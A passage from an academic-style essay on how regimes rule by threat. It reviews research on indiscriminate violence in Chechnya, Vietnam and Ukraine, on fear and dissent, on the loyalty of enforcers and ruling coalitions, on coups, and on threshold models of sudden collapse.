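| Indiscriminate | 15% | 15% | 10% |

A civilian facing selective violence obeys. If the violence is indiscriminate, he is safest with the rebels, who have weapons and hiding places. But if the rebels are so weak that joining them is riskier than staying at home, he stays at home, and the violence no longer affects whether he obeys. Indiscriminate violence should therefore backfire mainly where a rival can keep people safer than they would be at home. A ruling group with no armed rival may be able to use it without provoking resistance, though the killing gains little obedience.

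Real villagers also care about things other than survival. Someone whose brother has just died in an attack may join the rebels no matter how dangerous it is.

### Artillery fire in Chechnya

*Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) provides the best-known evidence against the idea that indiscriminate violence backfires. Lyall studied 159 Russian artillery strikes that killed at least 265 people in Chechen villages and towns between June 2000 and December 2005. Most of the strikes came from a base whose gunners practised "harassment and interdiction", firing at random times, without any sign of an enemy, so that insurgents never knew when it was safe to move. Lyall attributes most of the shelling from a second base to drunkenness and accidents, citing prosecutions of soldiers and complaints from villagers. Whether a village was shelled therefore had little to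 do with how its inhabitants had behaved.

Lyall paired each shelled village with one that the Russians had not shelled in the same period. He matched them on population, poverty, terrain, the presence of a Russian garrison and the number of recent insurgent attacks and Russian sweeps, among other things. He then counted insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike. The average fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. Shelling thus reduced attacks by about half an attack per village, or 24 per cent. Over all 159 strikes, there were about 81 fewer attacks as a result (margin of error 28 to 136). Lyall found no sign that the insurgents had moved their attacks to neighbouring villages.

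He suggests two explanations. Heavy violence can wreck the insurgents' supplies and drive away the people who feed them. Even lighter violence may turn villagers against insurgents who can't protect them and whose presence seems to attract fire. In other wars, civilians have petitioned rebels to stop fighting nearby or formed militias to keep them out, and whole villages have gone over to the government.

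The second explanation fits poorly with random shelling. If the shelling doesn't depend on what a village does, its inhabitants gain no safety by driving the insurgents out. They may have believed otherwise, since they couldn't see Russian firing orders. The shells may also have worked more directly, by making it dangerous for insurgents to move around, which was the stated purpose of the fire. In that case, the shelling would be closer to what Schelling called brute force than to a threat.

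A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva questioned whether the fire was random and criticized Lyall's analysis for lacking a theory to explain it. Lyall had anticipated the first objection, so he matched villages on their recent history of attacks and sweeps. His matching can't rule out that Russian officers knew something about particular villages that this history doesn't capture.

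Ninety days is also a short time. In *Random or Retributive?*, David Siroky and a co-author accept that indiscriminate violence reduced insurgent activity in the short term in the places it hit, but deny that this is enough to call it effective. They argue that researchers have neglected when and where the response comes, and have treated deliberate reprisals as random fire.

### Bombing in South Vietnam

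Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, reached the opposite conclusion. They combined records of American air strikes with ratings of more than 10,000 South Vietnamese hamlets. American advisers in each district had answered detailed questionnaires about every hamlet, which produced a five-point scale from full government control to full control by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. Kocher and his co-authors counted a hamlet as bombed if at least one strike fell within two kilometres of its centre in September 1969. They then compared hamlets that had the same rating in July:

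| Rating in July 1969 | Rating in December 1969 | Hamlets not bombed | Bombed hamlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Viet Cong control | Still under full Viet Cong control | 51% | 74% |
| Moderate Viet Cong control | Contested or under government control | 50% | 39% |
| Moderate government control | Contested or under Viet Cong control | 25% | 36% |

At every starting level of control, bombed hamlets shifted towards the Viet Cong more often, or away from them less often, than those that were not bombed. The difference was too small to rule out chance in hamlets that began as contested or under full government control. Bombs fell near only ten of the hamlets that began under full government control.

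American aircraft bombed hamlets under full Viet Cong control about ten times as often as those under full government control, so the comparison may only reflect where the insurgents were already strongest. Kocher and colleagues therefore matched bombed hamlets with others similar in population, wealth, terrain and the state of the surrounding district. A hamlet that began under full Viet Cong control was still about 13 percentage points more likely to stay that way if it had been near a strike.

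They also used the July and August ratings to predict which hamlets the Americans would bomb in September, then estimated the effect of this predicted bombing on control in December. The method works only if the earlier ratings affect control in December solely through the bombing and the September rating. That is a strong assumption in a war, because an offensive under way in July might not show up fully in the ratings until winter.

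Dell and Querubin, two economists, had a better source of chance variation. The Americans chose targets with an algorithm that rounded its scores, so two hamlets with almost identical scores could fall on opposite sides of a cut-off and receive different amounts of bombing. They found that bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government. They also compared areas on either side of the border between two military regions, and found that a strategy of overwhelming firepower probably led to more attacks and worse opinions of the Americans than one that tried harder to win people over.

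Some of those who ordered the bombing wanted to empty the villages, not to make villagers obey. One American general told a reporter that blasting the villages would drive peasants into refugee camps, and that without villages there would be no guerrillas. A leaflet dropped in some areas offered people safety if they left for the government side, and warned that those who stayed would never know when more bombs would fall. A peasant who accepted had to leave his home and probably his land. One who privately supported the government but stayed was in as much danger as his communist neighbour.

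### What could explain the difference

Lyall counted attacks, while Kocher and colleagues measured who controlled each hamlet. Insurgents rarely need to attack where they have full control and rarely can where the government does, so a fall in attacks could mean that either side had taken full control. In principle, shelling a Chechen village could reduce attacks while strengthening the insurgents there. This can't be ruled out, because nobody rated control of Chechen villages month by month.

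The insurgents also differed in ways that matter to Kalyvas's argument. Chechen fighters operated in small groups based in their own villages, where relatives and neighbours could put pressure on them. Their numbers fell from an estimated 10,000 or more at the start of the war to between 500 and 750 by 2005. The Viet Cong had a party hierarchy and the support of North Vietnam, so a hamlet that wanted them gone had little chance of persuading or expelling them. The people there faced the same obstacles as subjects who want to remove a ruling group. Kocher and colleagues suggest that this difference between the insurgencies is one reason the results contrast.

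The evidence from the two wars fits the prediction about rivals fairly well. Indiscriminate violence backfired where the rebels were strong enough to shelter people or to punish those who left them, and it reduced attacks where the rebels were weak. But two wars are not enough to establish the rule, and Lyall warns that the causation can run the other way, because shelling may help make insurgents weak.

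The amount of violence may matter too. According to Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II*, a magazine account of work by the political scientist Yuri Zhukov, a government is worst off if it uses some repression but too little, because it angers people while leaving the rebels able to respond. Zhukov tested this on more than 35,000 incidents of government violence in Chechnya between 2000 and 2012, and on data from 71 other countries. If he is right, a government that has started killing indiscriminately may be tempted to kill more people rather than stop. Violence on that scale might work because the rebels' supporters are dead or gone, so we could learn little from it about how threats affect the living.

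### Ukrainian districts after Stalin's famine

Both studies follow people for only a few months, but *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty* (Rozenas and Zhukov, 2019) covers eight decades of political behaviour in Ukraine after the famine of 1932–34, which killed more than three million people there. Historians disagree about whether Stalin's government intended to starve Ukrainians, but it certainly made the famine worse by sending agents from door to door to seize food, cutting off supplies to villages that missed their grain quotas, and stopping people from leaving to look for food. A village that missed its quota had to make up the difference from its next harvest. After a crop failure, many villages could not obey however frightened they were, so the punishments did not meet Kalyvas's first condition.

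Rozenas and Zhukov compared 386 districts. Places that lost more people may have differed politically before the famine, so the two researchers used the weather of 1931 and 1932 to isolate part of the difference. Unusual heat, cold or rain ruined harvests and led to more deaths, but did not depend on anybody's politics. They then estimated what happened to later behaviour when a district's famine death rate doubled. The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely districts normally differ from one another:

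| Behaviour | Moscow's ability to punish it | Effect of doubling famine deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to Soviet partisans, 1941–44 | Mostly weak | +0.77 |
| Votes against Soviet candidates, 1946–58 | Strong | −0.45 |
| Anti-Soviet protests, 1987–91 | Mostly weak | +0.45 |
| Votes against pro-Russian parties, 2002–14 | Weak | +0.36 |
| Protests against the pro-Russian president Viktor Yanukovych, 2009–13 | Weak | +0.50 |

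The districts that had suffered most in the famine behaved more loyally than others when Moscow could punish dissent, but were more hostile when it couldn't. Rozenas and Zhukov attribute this to preference falsification. The famine left people with both a grievance and a vivid idea of what Moscow was capable of, and they hid the grievance as long as Moscow remained dangerous.

The table's two rows about voting are the most convincing, because they hold up whether or not the comparison uses the weather, and they compare the same kind of act under different conditions. In the elections of 1946–58, a voter could only accept or reject the single official candidate, and officials could often see which he did. Both effects on protest almost disappear in a simple comparison that does not use the weather. Opposition to the partisans is measured indirectly, by how few camps they had in a district.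 Partisans depended on local people for food and shelter, so a lack of camps may indicate hostility, but famine may also have left some districts with less to give.

The weather might have affected later politics other than through the famine. To check this, Rozenas and Zhukov looked at western Ukraine, which had a similar climate but was outside the Soviet Union until 1939 and escaped the famine. Bad weather in the early 1930s did not predict later political behaviour there in the same way.

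A survey of 1,246 people in eastern Ukraine in 2017 produced a similar result for individuals. People who said they had lost relatives in the famine were more opposed to pro-Russian armed groups than others were, by 0.38 points on an index. The difference vanished where those groups had recently ruled for 90 days, the longest period in the sample. However, people who already dislike Russia may be more likely to know, or to mention, that the famine killed a relative.

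These results mean that mass violence may produce obedience that lasts only while people expect more violence. They also suggest that this obedience can be half-hearted. *Fighting for Tyranny* (Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov, 2023) uses more than 100 million Red Army personnel records from the Second World War. Soldiers from places that had suffered more repression under Stalin were more likely to fight to the death and less likely to shirk, but they won fewer medals for bravery. Soldiers who fear their own government may do whatever it can check but take no further risks.

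Sometimes people neither obey nor resist. *Stalin's terror and the long-term political effects of mass repression* (Zhukov and Talibova, 2018) found that communities with more arrests under Stalin had lower turnout in Russian elections between 2003 and 2012. Low turnout is hard to interpret because people could be staying home out of fear, disgust or a belief that politics is best avoided.

### Fear as a feeling

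Fear is an emotion as well as a calculation of risk, and the emotion can change the calculation. Suppose an opposition supporter values going to a rally at 10 and would lose 100 if the police arrested him. When calm, he puts the chance of arrest at 5 per cent, so he goes because his expected loss of 5 is less than 10. If fear raises his estimate to 15 per cent, his expected loss rises to 15 and he stays at home, even though the police have no more officers than before. Fear may also keep him at home without changing his estimate, by making him less willing to take risks.

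Young (2019), in *The Psychology of State Repression*, tested whether fear affects dissent among 671 opposition supporters in Zimbabwe, where the ruling party had a long record of violence against its opponents. She randomly assigned some of them to think about things that frightened them, which made them mildly fearful, and the others to do a neutral exercise. She then measured dissent by what people said they would do in hypothetical situations and by what they did when they had a real choice.

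Fear reduced both measures substantially. It also made people more pessimistic about the risks and prospects of dissent, and less willing to take risks in general. Since Young assigned the exercises at random, the frightened participants did not on average live in more dangerous places or have more to lose. The government's actual power to punish them was also the same, so fear must have caused the difference.

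This is strong evidence that a passing feeling can change a decision made soon afterwards, but it can't show how long the effect lasts. People who live under threat for years may get used to it, or grow more fearful each time they see soldiers in the street. The exercise also left out most of what accompanies real violence. If the police beat someone's friend, that person may be angry as well as afraid, and anger can push people towards the risks that fear makes them avoid. On the other hand, Young could induce only mild fear, while a government that tortures people can induce much stronger fear.

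If fear wears off within hours, a ruling group would have to time its violence, for example by sending soldiers through a district just before an election. If fear lasts for years, one massacre might keep people obedient for a generation. In the Ukrainian results, people in the worst-hit districts became more defiant than others when Moscow weakened, which is evidence that learned fear alone does not keep people obedient for life.

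In later work, Young found that people reacted differently to actual repression. For *Repression and Dissent in Moments of Uncertainty* (2024), LeBas and Young interviewed the same Zimbabweans more than once in the months around the 2018 election, the first after Robert Mugabe lost power. Soldiers shot and killed civilians in the capital two days after the vote. According to a conference summary by LeBas, people exposed to repression became more willing to dissent, and so did people exposed to others' dissent. The second result differs from the Hong Kong experiment, where news of a larger march kept some students at home.

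The two Zimbabwean studies are compatible. Young's experiment changed how people felt while the political situation stayed the same, whereas in 2018 people saw violence when many thought that power might change hands. LeBas and Young also measured what people intended to do, which may be bolder than what they would actually do. If the backlash was real, it suggests that violence is riskier for a ruling group when its subjects already doubt that the group will last, which is also when the group is most likely to use violence.

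### Successful threats leave nothing to count

Research on repression faces a selection problem, because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. Imagine two towns of 1,000 people. In the first, the police could arrest anyone who protested, so nobody protests and they make no arrests. In the second, the police are weak, 200 people protest, and the police arrest 20 of them. The threat is stronger in the first town, but a researcher who measures repression by counting arrests will find more protest in the town with more arrests and may wrongly conclude that repression causes protest.

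Interviews can mislead in the same way. Former rebels often say they took up arms because soldiers had killed a relative or burned their village. Lyall points out that nobody interviews the people who considered joining for the same reason and decided it was too dangerous. To know whether the violence increased the number of rebels, a researcher would need to count both groups.

A rise in the number of rebel bands does not always mean that more people are resisting. In 1941, German soldiers destroyed the Russian village of Liakhovo after partisans attacked a German convoy. The number of partisan bands in the surrounding area then rose from 39 to 74. The historian Alexander Hill found that the partisans had split their bands in half because it had become too dangerous to gather in large groups. German repression contained the partisans until the autumn of 1943, when people could see that Germany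 was losing the war.

Lyall's comparison of shelled villages with similar ones avoids some of these errors, but it can only measure what happens when a government adds violence to a war already under way. The unshelled villages were also under threat of Russian violence, so he had no unthreatened villages for comparison. Rozenas and Zhukov came closer to measuring the threat itself by following the same districts as Moscow's power to punish them rose and fell. Even there, a count of killings would have been misleading, because most of Moscow's new violence after the war fell on western Ukraine and the Baltic states, which had not gone through the famine because Moscow took them over later. In the districts that had starved, people voted for the official candidates.

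## What keeps the ruling group and its enforcers together

A ruling group needs people to fire its shells and make its arrests. Hume thought that a sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor could drive his subjects "like brute beasts", but had to lead his mamluks (slave soldiers) or praetorians (bodyguards) "like men, by their opinion". He added that a government is very secure if "those who have the force in their hands" think it useful, even if nobody else does. By that standard, a regime with its soldiers' support can be safe even if nearly everyone else hates it.

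Fear of a superior can't fully explain why soldiers obey. If a soldier shoots because his sergeant would punish him for refusing, something must make the sergeant willing to punish him. The same applies at every rank up to the ruler, who can't overpower an army by himself. Some of the obedience must therefore come from something else, such as a reward, a danger the enforcers share with the ruler, or each enforcer's expectation that the others will obey.

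Kavka's three guards each obeyed for fear of the other two, which shows that guards' expectations of one another can be enough to keep them obedient. But guards who live in one barracks can agree to disobey together more easily than strangers in a crowd can, and they are armed. A ruler who relies on this mutual fear therefore has to keep the guards from trusting one another.

Rewards avoid that problem, but a rival can then buy the guards' loyalty too. In AD 193 the praetorians murdered the emperor Pertinax and offered the throne to the highest bidder. Cassius Dio, a historian who was then a senator in Rome, reports that Didius Julianus won by promising each man 25,000 sesterces. About nine weeks later a rival general marched on Rome, and the praetorians abandoned Julianus.

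Shared danger keeps enforcers loyal only if they can't escape it by deserting. Suppose a policeman gains 10 if he stays loyal and the regime survives, and loses 50 if he deserts and it survives. If it falls, loyal policemen lose 60 in reprisals and deserters are pardoned. He does better to stay loyal if he thinks the chance of collapse is below 50 per cent. If he would lose 240 in reprisals, he should desert once that chance passes 20 per cent. Harsher reprisals make him leave sooner because leaving protects him from them. But if the new government would punish him just as harshly after he deserted, he never gains by leaving. A ruler therefore has a reason to involve his enforcers in crimes that nobody will forgive, and his opponents have a reason to offer believable pardons.

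### Why a ruler needs supporters who can depose him

A leader usually has to pay his supporters after they have helped him win power, when he may no longer need them. No outside court can enforce his promises to them. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) argues that they will believe those promises only if he lets them keep the ability to depose him.

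In Myerson's model, a ruler collects revenue until a challenger attacks, and each side's chance of winning depends on how many captains fight for it. Each captain bears a cost to fight, in the hope of an income for as long as his leader stays in power. In a numerical example, taking a year as the unit of time, revenue is 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and fighting costs a captain 5. Each side has 30 captains, so their chances are even. A captain will then fight for an income of 2.5 a year, so the ruler pays his captains a total of 75 a year and keeps 15.

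Paying his captains and keeping 15 of the 90 a year is worth 100 to the ruler, allowing for the battles he may lose and the lower value of future income. If he stops paying, and his captains can only refuse to fight next time, he keeps all 90 a year until the next challenger arrives, which is worth 360. He would therefore cheat them, and since they can foresee this, nobody joins him. If the captains can depose him as soon as he cheats, cheating is worth nothing to him, so he pays. This limit on his power makes him stronger because captains are then willing to join him.

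The captains also have to find out when the ruler cheats one of them. Myerson thinks spreading this news is an important function of a royal court, where the ruler's main supporters meet regularly and even one man's absence can warn the others. A ruler who deals with each captain separately can drop some of them without the rest noticing. In the example, such a ruler can't raise any force against rivals who have more than about 12 captains. Captains who receive their pay have no reason to complain falsely, because they would lose a valuable position if the court stopped trusting the ruler.

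The court protects only people its members care about. If the members see a group as outsiders, the ruler can cheat that group without losing his supporters' trust. A ruling group can therefore treat its own members fairly while it robs everyone else.

Stalin and Ivan the Terrible don't fit Myerson's model easily, since both terrorised their own courtiers. He treats them as exceptions whose early supporters misjudged them. That explanation is plausible for the rise to power, when a leader can't yet frighten anyone into following him. Myerson also says that an established tyrant can keep his courtiers too suspicious of one another to act together, much like Kavka's guards. The model implies that such a regime should be weak against a serious challenger, but Stalin's regime survived the German invasion.

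Myerson's ruler is especially tempted to cheat his captains because he needs them only for occasional battles. A group that rules by threat needs its police every day, so it would soon suffer if it stopped paying them. It is more tempted to withhold rewards it owes for past services, such as a promised estate or a seat in the government.

### Controlling subjects and sharing power with allies

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik distinguished two problems that every dictator faces, controlling the masses and sharing power with the allies who help him do it. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) reports Svolik's count of 303 authoritarian rulers who lost power between 1945 and 2002, 205 of them to coups. The count excludes rulers who died in office or left under their regime's own rules.

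If a ruler relies on soldiers to suppress protests, they gain weapons and bargaining power that they can use against him. Unrest can also give his allies a reason to replace him before they lose power along with him. Egorov and Sonin cite a study of sub-Saharan Africa in which popular unrest made coups more likely.

Selectorate theory explains why allies may stay loyal even when a ruler pays them little. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). A ruler's "winning coalition" is the group of supporters he needs to stay in power, and the "selectorate" is the larger pool from which he could choose them. If a supporter helps a rival take power, the rival may later replace him with somebody else.

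A ruler keeps more for himself when his coalition is small and he could easily replace its members. Suppose he collects 100 a year and needs ten supporters, any one of whom could bring him down by deserting. A rival offers his own ten backers everything he collects in his first year, or 10 each. For the next five years, the rival will choose his supporters at random from everyone eligible and pay them what the current ruler pays now. If 1,000 people are eligible, a deserter has a 1 per cent chance of keeping his place, and the current ruler can hold his supporters by paying each about 1.7 a year. If only 20 are eligible, the chance is 50 per cent and the current ruler has to pay each about 2.9 a year.

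The theory also predicts that rulers with small coalitions provide fewer public goods. A ruler who needs ten supporters can buy each of them a house, but one who needs a million would do better to spend the money on roads.

In their 2008 paper *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued that the book's statistical tests hadn't properly separated coalition size from democracy in general. When they corrected for this, most of the results they re-examined did not hold. The size of a dictator's coalition is also hard to measure, because outsiders rarely know which supporters he needs to stay in power.

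In the example from Myerson's model, the ruler pays his supporters so little because his rival can't promise permanent places to those who desert. This suggests another weakness, since supporters would have less reason to stay with the ruler if they could depose the rival for breaking such a promise.

### Three men who could expel one another

Members of a ruling group may also stay together because each fears what would happen after a split. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models this. In the model, each member has a fixed amount of power, and any coalition with more than half the total can expel everyone else. Those who remain divide the spoils in proportion to their power, but they can't make binding promises, so they may later turn on one another.

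Suppose three men have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker. The man with 3 therefore refuses to join either of the others, and the man with 4 refuses to join the man with 5. All three stay, although none trusts the others. If their powers are 3, 4 and 10, the strongest has more power than the other two combined and rules alone.

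Egorov and Sonin apply the model to Stalin's death, giving five Soviet leaders powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. Stalin has 20 and the other four have 22 together, but the group is stable. If the four removed Stalin, the three weakest would have a combined 12 and could expel Beria, the head of the secret police, who has 10, so Beria won't join a plot against Stalin. When Stalin died in 1953, the other three did remove Beria. The model implies that those three, Khrushchev, Malenkov and Bulganin, should then have stayed together, but within five years Khrushchev had pushed out the other two.

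The model assumes that the stronger side always wins. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, let the weaker side win sometimes. If the attackers have power *a* and the defenders *d*, the attackers win with probability *a*^α/(*a*^α + *d*^α), where a higher α makes strength more decisive. With α equal to 2 and powers of 3, 4 and 5, the possible alliances look like this:

| Alliance | Chance of expelling the third man | Weaker ally's chance of ending up alone in power | Weaker ally's share if nobody fights |
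|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 against 5 | 66% | 24% | 25% |
| 3 and 5 against 4 | 80% | 21% | 25% |
| 4 and 5 against 3 | 90% | 35% | 33% |

The man with 4 now has a reason to join the man with 5. He knows his ally will turn on him, but his chance of winning that fight is good enough to justify the risk. The arrangement was stable when the stronger side always won, but it no longer is.

Making strength more decisive doesn't always restore peace. If α is 6, no pair would agree to attack, but the man with strength 4 can attack the man with strength 5 alone. The man with strength 3 would have preferred peace and a quarter of the spoils. Once the attack begins, he has about a 13 per cent chance of ending up in power if he joins the attacker, 7 per cent if he stays out and 4 per cent if he joins the defender. He therefore joins the attacker, who has about a 75 per cent chance of ending up as sole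 ruler.

Polborn and Polborn conclude that most divisions of power among three rulers are unstable. They cite the Soviet leadership after Lenin died in 1924. Stalin first joined Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky, then joined Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky against Kamenev and Zinoviev, and then turned on his remaining allies.

The model probably makes fighting look too attractive, because its losers forfeit only their share of the spoils, whereas Stalin's defeated rivals lost their lives. In the table's last row, the man with 4 gains so little by attacking that he would not do it if he valued his life at even 3 per cent of the total spoils. Real ruling groups also have parties, councils and customs that help them keep bargains. Egorov and Sonin cite research finding that African ruling coalitions are relatively large and represent ethnic groups roughly in proportion, which is hard to explain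 if rulers usually fight until one has everything.

### Loyal subordinates and able ones

A ruler can try to protect himself by choosing subordinates who are unlikely to betray him, but the most capable ones may be the most dangerous. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) describes a ruler who depends on a subordinate to tell him when he is vulnerable. If the subordinate lies and says he is safe, the ruler may not protect himself and may lose power, in which case his successor will reward the subordinate. But if the ruler turns out to have been safe after all, he survives and punishes the subordinate for lying.

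An abler subordinate may be just as honest as a less able one, but he will betray the ruler for a smaller reward because he is better at judging when the ruler will fall and be unable to punish him. Suppose a loyal subordinate earns 10, a traitor who is caught loses 90, and the ruler is vulnerable half the time. A subordinate who judges correctly 60 per cent of the time whether the ruler is vulnerable will betray him only for a reward above about 77, because he may be wrong. One who is right 90 per cent of the time will do it for anything above about 21.

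The trade-off between loyalty and competence gets worse when the ruler has more to lose. A ruler who has killed his opponents can expect them to kill him if they win, so he cares more about avoiding betrayal and accepts less competent advisers. They give him worse advice, which increases his risk of a disastrous mistake. Egorov and Sonin use the term "degenerate autocracy" for a regime in which repression and incompetence reinforce each other. They offer Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 as an example, noting that Putin had given high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards and ignored experts who doubted the plan.

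The model also has an equilibrium in which rulers spare defeated opponents and can therefore risk appointing abler subordinates. In nineteenth-century Mexico, 17 of 54 leaders held office more than once, so leaders there often survived losing power. Francisco Franco appointed capable economic reformers in Spain in the late 1950s, after repression had fallen sharply.

A ruler can also ask several advisers instead of one. Each adviser then has to guess whether the others will lie too, just as each person in a crowd has to guess whether the others will rebel. This uncertainty makes betrayal riskier, so the ruler can safely appoint more capable people.

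The evidence that rulers choose loyalty over competence is stronger than the evidence that this choice caused any particular war. Egorov and Sonin cite a study of 12,000 Chinese military appointments, which found that the regime favoured politically loyal officers over those with combat experience when it became more worried about threats at home. Another study found that purges during the Cultural Revolution removed the most competent members of the elite. Even a well-informed ruler can misjudge his chances, so a disastrous invasion is not necessarily the result of bad advice.

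Rulers also organise their armies to prevent coups. In *Coup-Proofing* (1999), James Quinlivan described how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria gave key commands to relatives or members of a trusted community, built a second army to balance the regular one, and set several security agencies to watch the soldiers and one another. These measures make it harder for officers to plot a coup, but also to cooperate in battle.

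In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge traced how guarding against coups weakened Iraq's army. Early in the war with Iran, Saddam Hussein restricted training, promoted officers for loyalty and kept tight control over battlefield decisions. After serious defeats, he loosened these restrictions for part of the army, which fought much better in 1988. Iran was also exhausted by then, and Iraq was using chemical weapons heavily, so better organisation doesn't fully explain the improvement. An army that fights badly against a foreign enemy may still be good enough to control unarmed subjects, so a ruling group with no serious foreign enemy risks less by guarding against coups in this way.

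### Soldiers who want to be on the winning side

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh argued that a coup is usually a coordination game. Most officers want to avoid fighting their colleagues and to end up on the winning side, so they try to work out what the other officers will do. Singh contrasted this with seeing a coup as a battle, which the stronger force should win, or as an election, in which officers should support the side they prefer.

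This explains why plotters often go to the radio station first. Announcing that they already control the country can persuade undecided officers that resistance is pointless, which may make the claim true. This works best if the plotters sound confident and nobody contradicts them. In June 1979, junior soldiers in Ghana freed Jerry Rawlings, an air force officer on trial for a failed mutiny, and took him to the radio station to announce a revolt. Loyal officers broadcast replies, but the rebels had won by the end of the day.

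Singh interviewed participants in Ghana's coups and compared coup attempts around the world in the second half of the twentieth century. Attempts led by the most senior officers succeeded much more often than those led from the lower ranks. This fits his argument, because generals can call meetings and sound out other commanders, while a sergeant who does so attracts suspicion. But generals also command more troops and may wait for better opportunities, so their success doesn't by itself rule out the other explanations. Participants interviewed years later may also remember their choices as more calculating, or less political, than they were.

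Officers, like the officials Tullock thought most dangerous to a dictator, are few enough to act together, and they already have weapons. A ruler can therefore lose control of them very quickly, as Nicolae Ceaușescu did in Romania in December 1989.

On 17 December, Romanian soldiers and security forces fired on protesters in the city of Timișoara. Four days later Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to show how much support he had, and part of the crowd began to jeer on live television. Egorov and Sonin note that he looked surprised and had apparently overestimated his support in the army and security services too. That night his forces shot protesters in the capital. The next morning the defence minister, Vasile Milea, died of a gunshot wound. The authorities called it suicide, but many soldiers believed Ceaușescu had ordered him killed for refusing to shoot. General Victor Stănculescu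 replaced Milea and ordered the troops back to barracks. By early afternoon Ceaușescu had fled by helicopter, and on 25 December soldiers shot him and his wife after a brief trial.

The same army protected Ceaușescu one night and abandoned him the next day. Few soldiers can have changed their opinion of him that quickly, so a better explanation is that they changed what they expected of one another. Stănculescu's order mattered because each unit could assume that the others had received it too. He had helped direct the repression in Timișoara, so even an officer deeply involved in the violence could believe he had a future if he changed sides. Historians still disagree about how much of this insiders had planned. Most of the roughly 1,100 deaths came after Ceaușescu fled, in fighting between people who didn't know which side others were on.

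### What makes an enforcer committed

The committed minorities in the opinion studies only kept repeating one view. A committed enforcer has the harder task of carrying out the group's threats even when he would be safer or richer if he stopped. A well-paid policeman who has never had a better offer may look just as committed, and the ruler may be able to tell the two apart only when his regime seems about to fall.

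Not every enforcer has to be committed. Suppose ten committed men can reliably arrest any one of their 90 colleagues who disobeys. They can make all 90 obey by announcing the order in which they will arrest people who disobey. The first person on the list obeys because he would certainly be arrested, so the second knows he would be arrested if he disobeyed, and so on down the list. The ten don't need to be threatened themselves, so no further group has to keep them in line. But the 90 are armed, and if enough of them refuse together, they can overpower the ten. Committed enforcers therefore help most when they can prevent the others from organising, for example by serving as officers or informers in every unit.

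A group can find committed members by making membership a hardship. Someone who joins an illegal party when it offers only prison and poverty probably believes in its cause. After the party wins, people also join to advance their careers, so enthusiasm becomes weaker evidence of belief. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) that regimes born in violent social revolutions last unusually long, partly because years of fighting produce a united leadership and a loyal army. But weak movements may not survive such fighting, so some of the survivors' commitment may predate it.

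Groups can also make people more committed after they join. Soldiers who have lived and fought together may risk their lives for one another even if they care little about the government. Shared crimes can tie them together too, because each can expose the others and all may fear the same trial. Some rulers have recruited guards from abroad or taken them from their families as boys, so that they had few friends among the people they controlled. (Machines that obeyed whoever commanded them would make all this unnecessary.)

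Enforcers who are loyal to one another may still turn on their ruler. Egypt's sultans bought mamluks as boys and trained them together, partly to have soldiers with no other attachments. In 1250 a new sultan, Turanshah, began replacing his father's mamluks with his own favourites. His father's mamluks murdered him, and mamluk commanders then ruled Egypt for more than two and a half centuries.

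## How rule by threat collapses

Insiders bring down most authoritarian rulers, but sometimes their subjects do, and a regime that looked solid falls within months. The game of three subjects can't explain such speed, because its players are all alike. Real people differ in how many others must act before they will take a risk themselves. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how much the outcome can depend on the exact pattern of those differences.

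Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person joins in. Joining a riot gets safer as the riot grows, so someone with a lot to lose waits for a bigger crowd. In a crowd of 100 people, one might have a threshold of 0, another a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window even though nobody else has. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting.

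If the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the first man breaks a window, nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. He concluded that inferring what people want from what a crowd does is risky.

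The example is artificial, but ordinary crowds can change just as suddenly. Suppose the thresholds in a large crowd follow a bell curve with an average of 25 per cent, a case Granovetter also considered. If the standard deviation is 12 percentage points, the protest stops when about 4 per cent have joined. If it is 13 points, nearly everyone joins. The average person is no angrier or braver than before, and an opinion poll would probably miss the change.

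A ruling group could stop the riot of 100 by arresting only the person with threshold 1. If it instead arrested the 20 people with the highest thresholds, the other 80 would still riot. But a single gap in thresholds may not prevent a riot for long, because a little randomness in people's behaviour makes crowds less sensitive to such gaps (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020). In the crowd that stopped at one rioter, two people have a threshold of 2. If either of them joins on a whim, the other follows, and then so does everyone else.

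### Why nobody sees it coming

Nobody can see another person's threshold, and people under a dictator have good reason to conceal theirs. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argued that people who dislike their government hide it as long as the opposition looks weak. This preference falsification makes the government look stronger, so others hide their dislike too. A trivial event that makes the opposition seem slightly larger can then lead a few people to oppose the government openly, and their example leads more to join them. The uprising surprises both the ruler and the people who overthrow him, because each person knew only his own views.

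In an interview with Persuasion, an online magazine, Kuran recalled that just weeks before the Russian monarchy fell in February 1917, Lenin told an audience he would never see the great revolution. The Iranian revolution of 1979 and the Arab Spring also took almost everyone by surprise. Afterwards such events look inevitable, partly because people who were content under the old regime now have reason to hide it, and start saying they always hated it.

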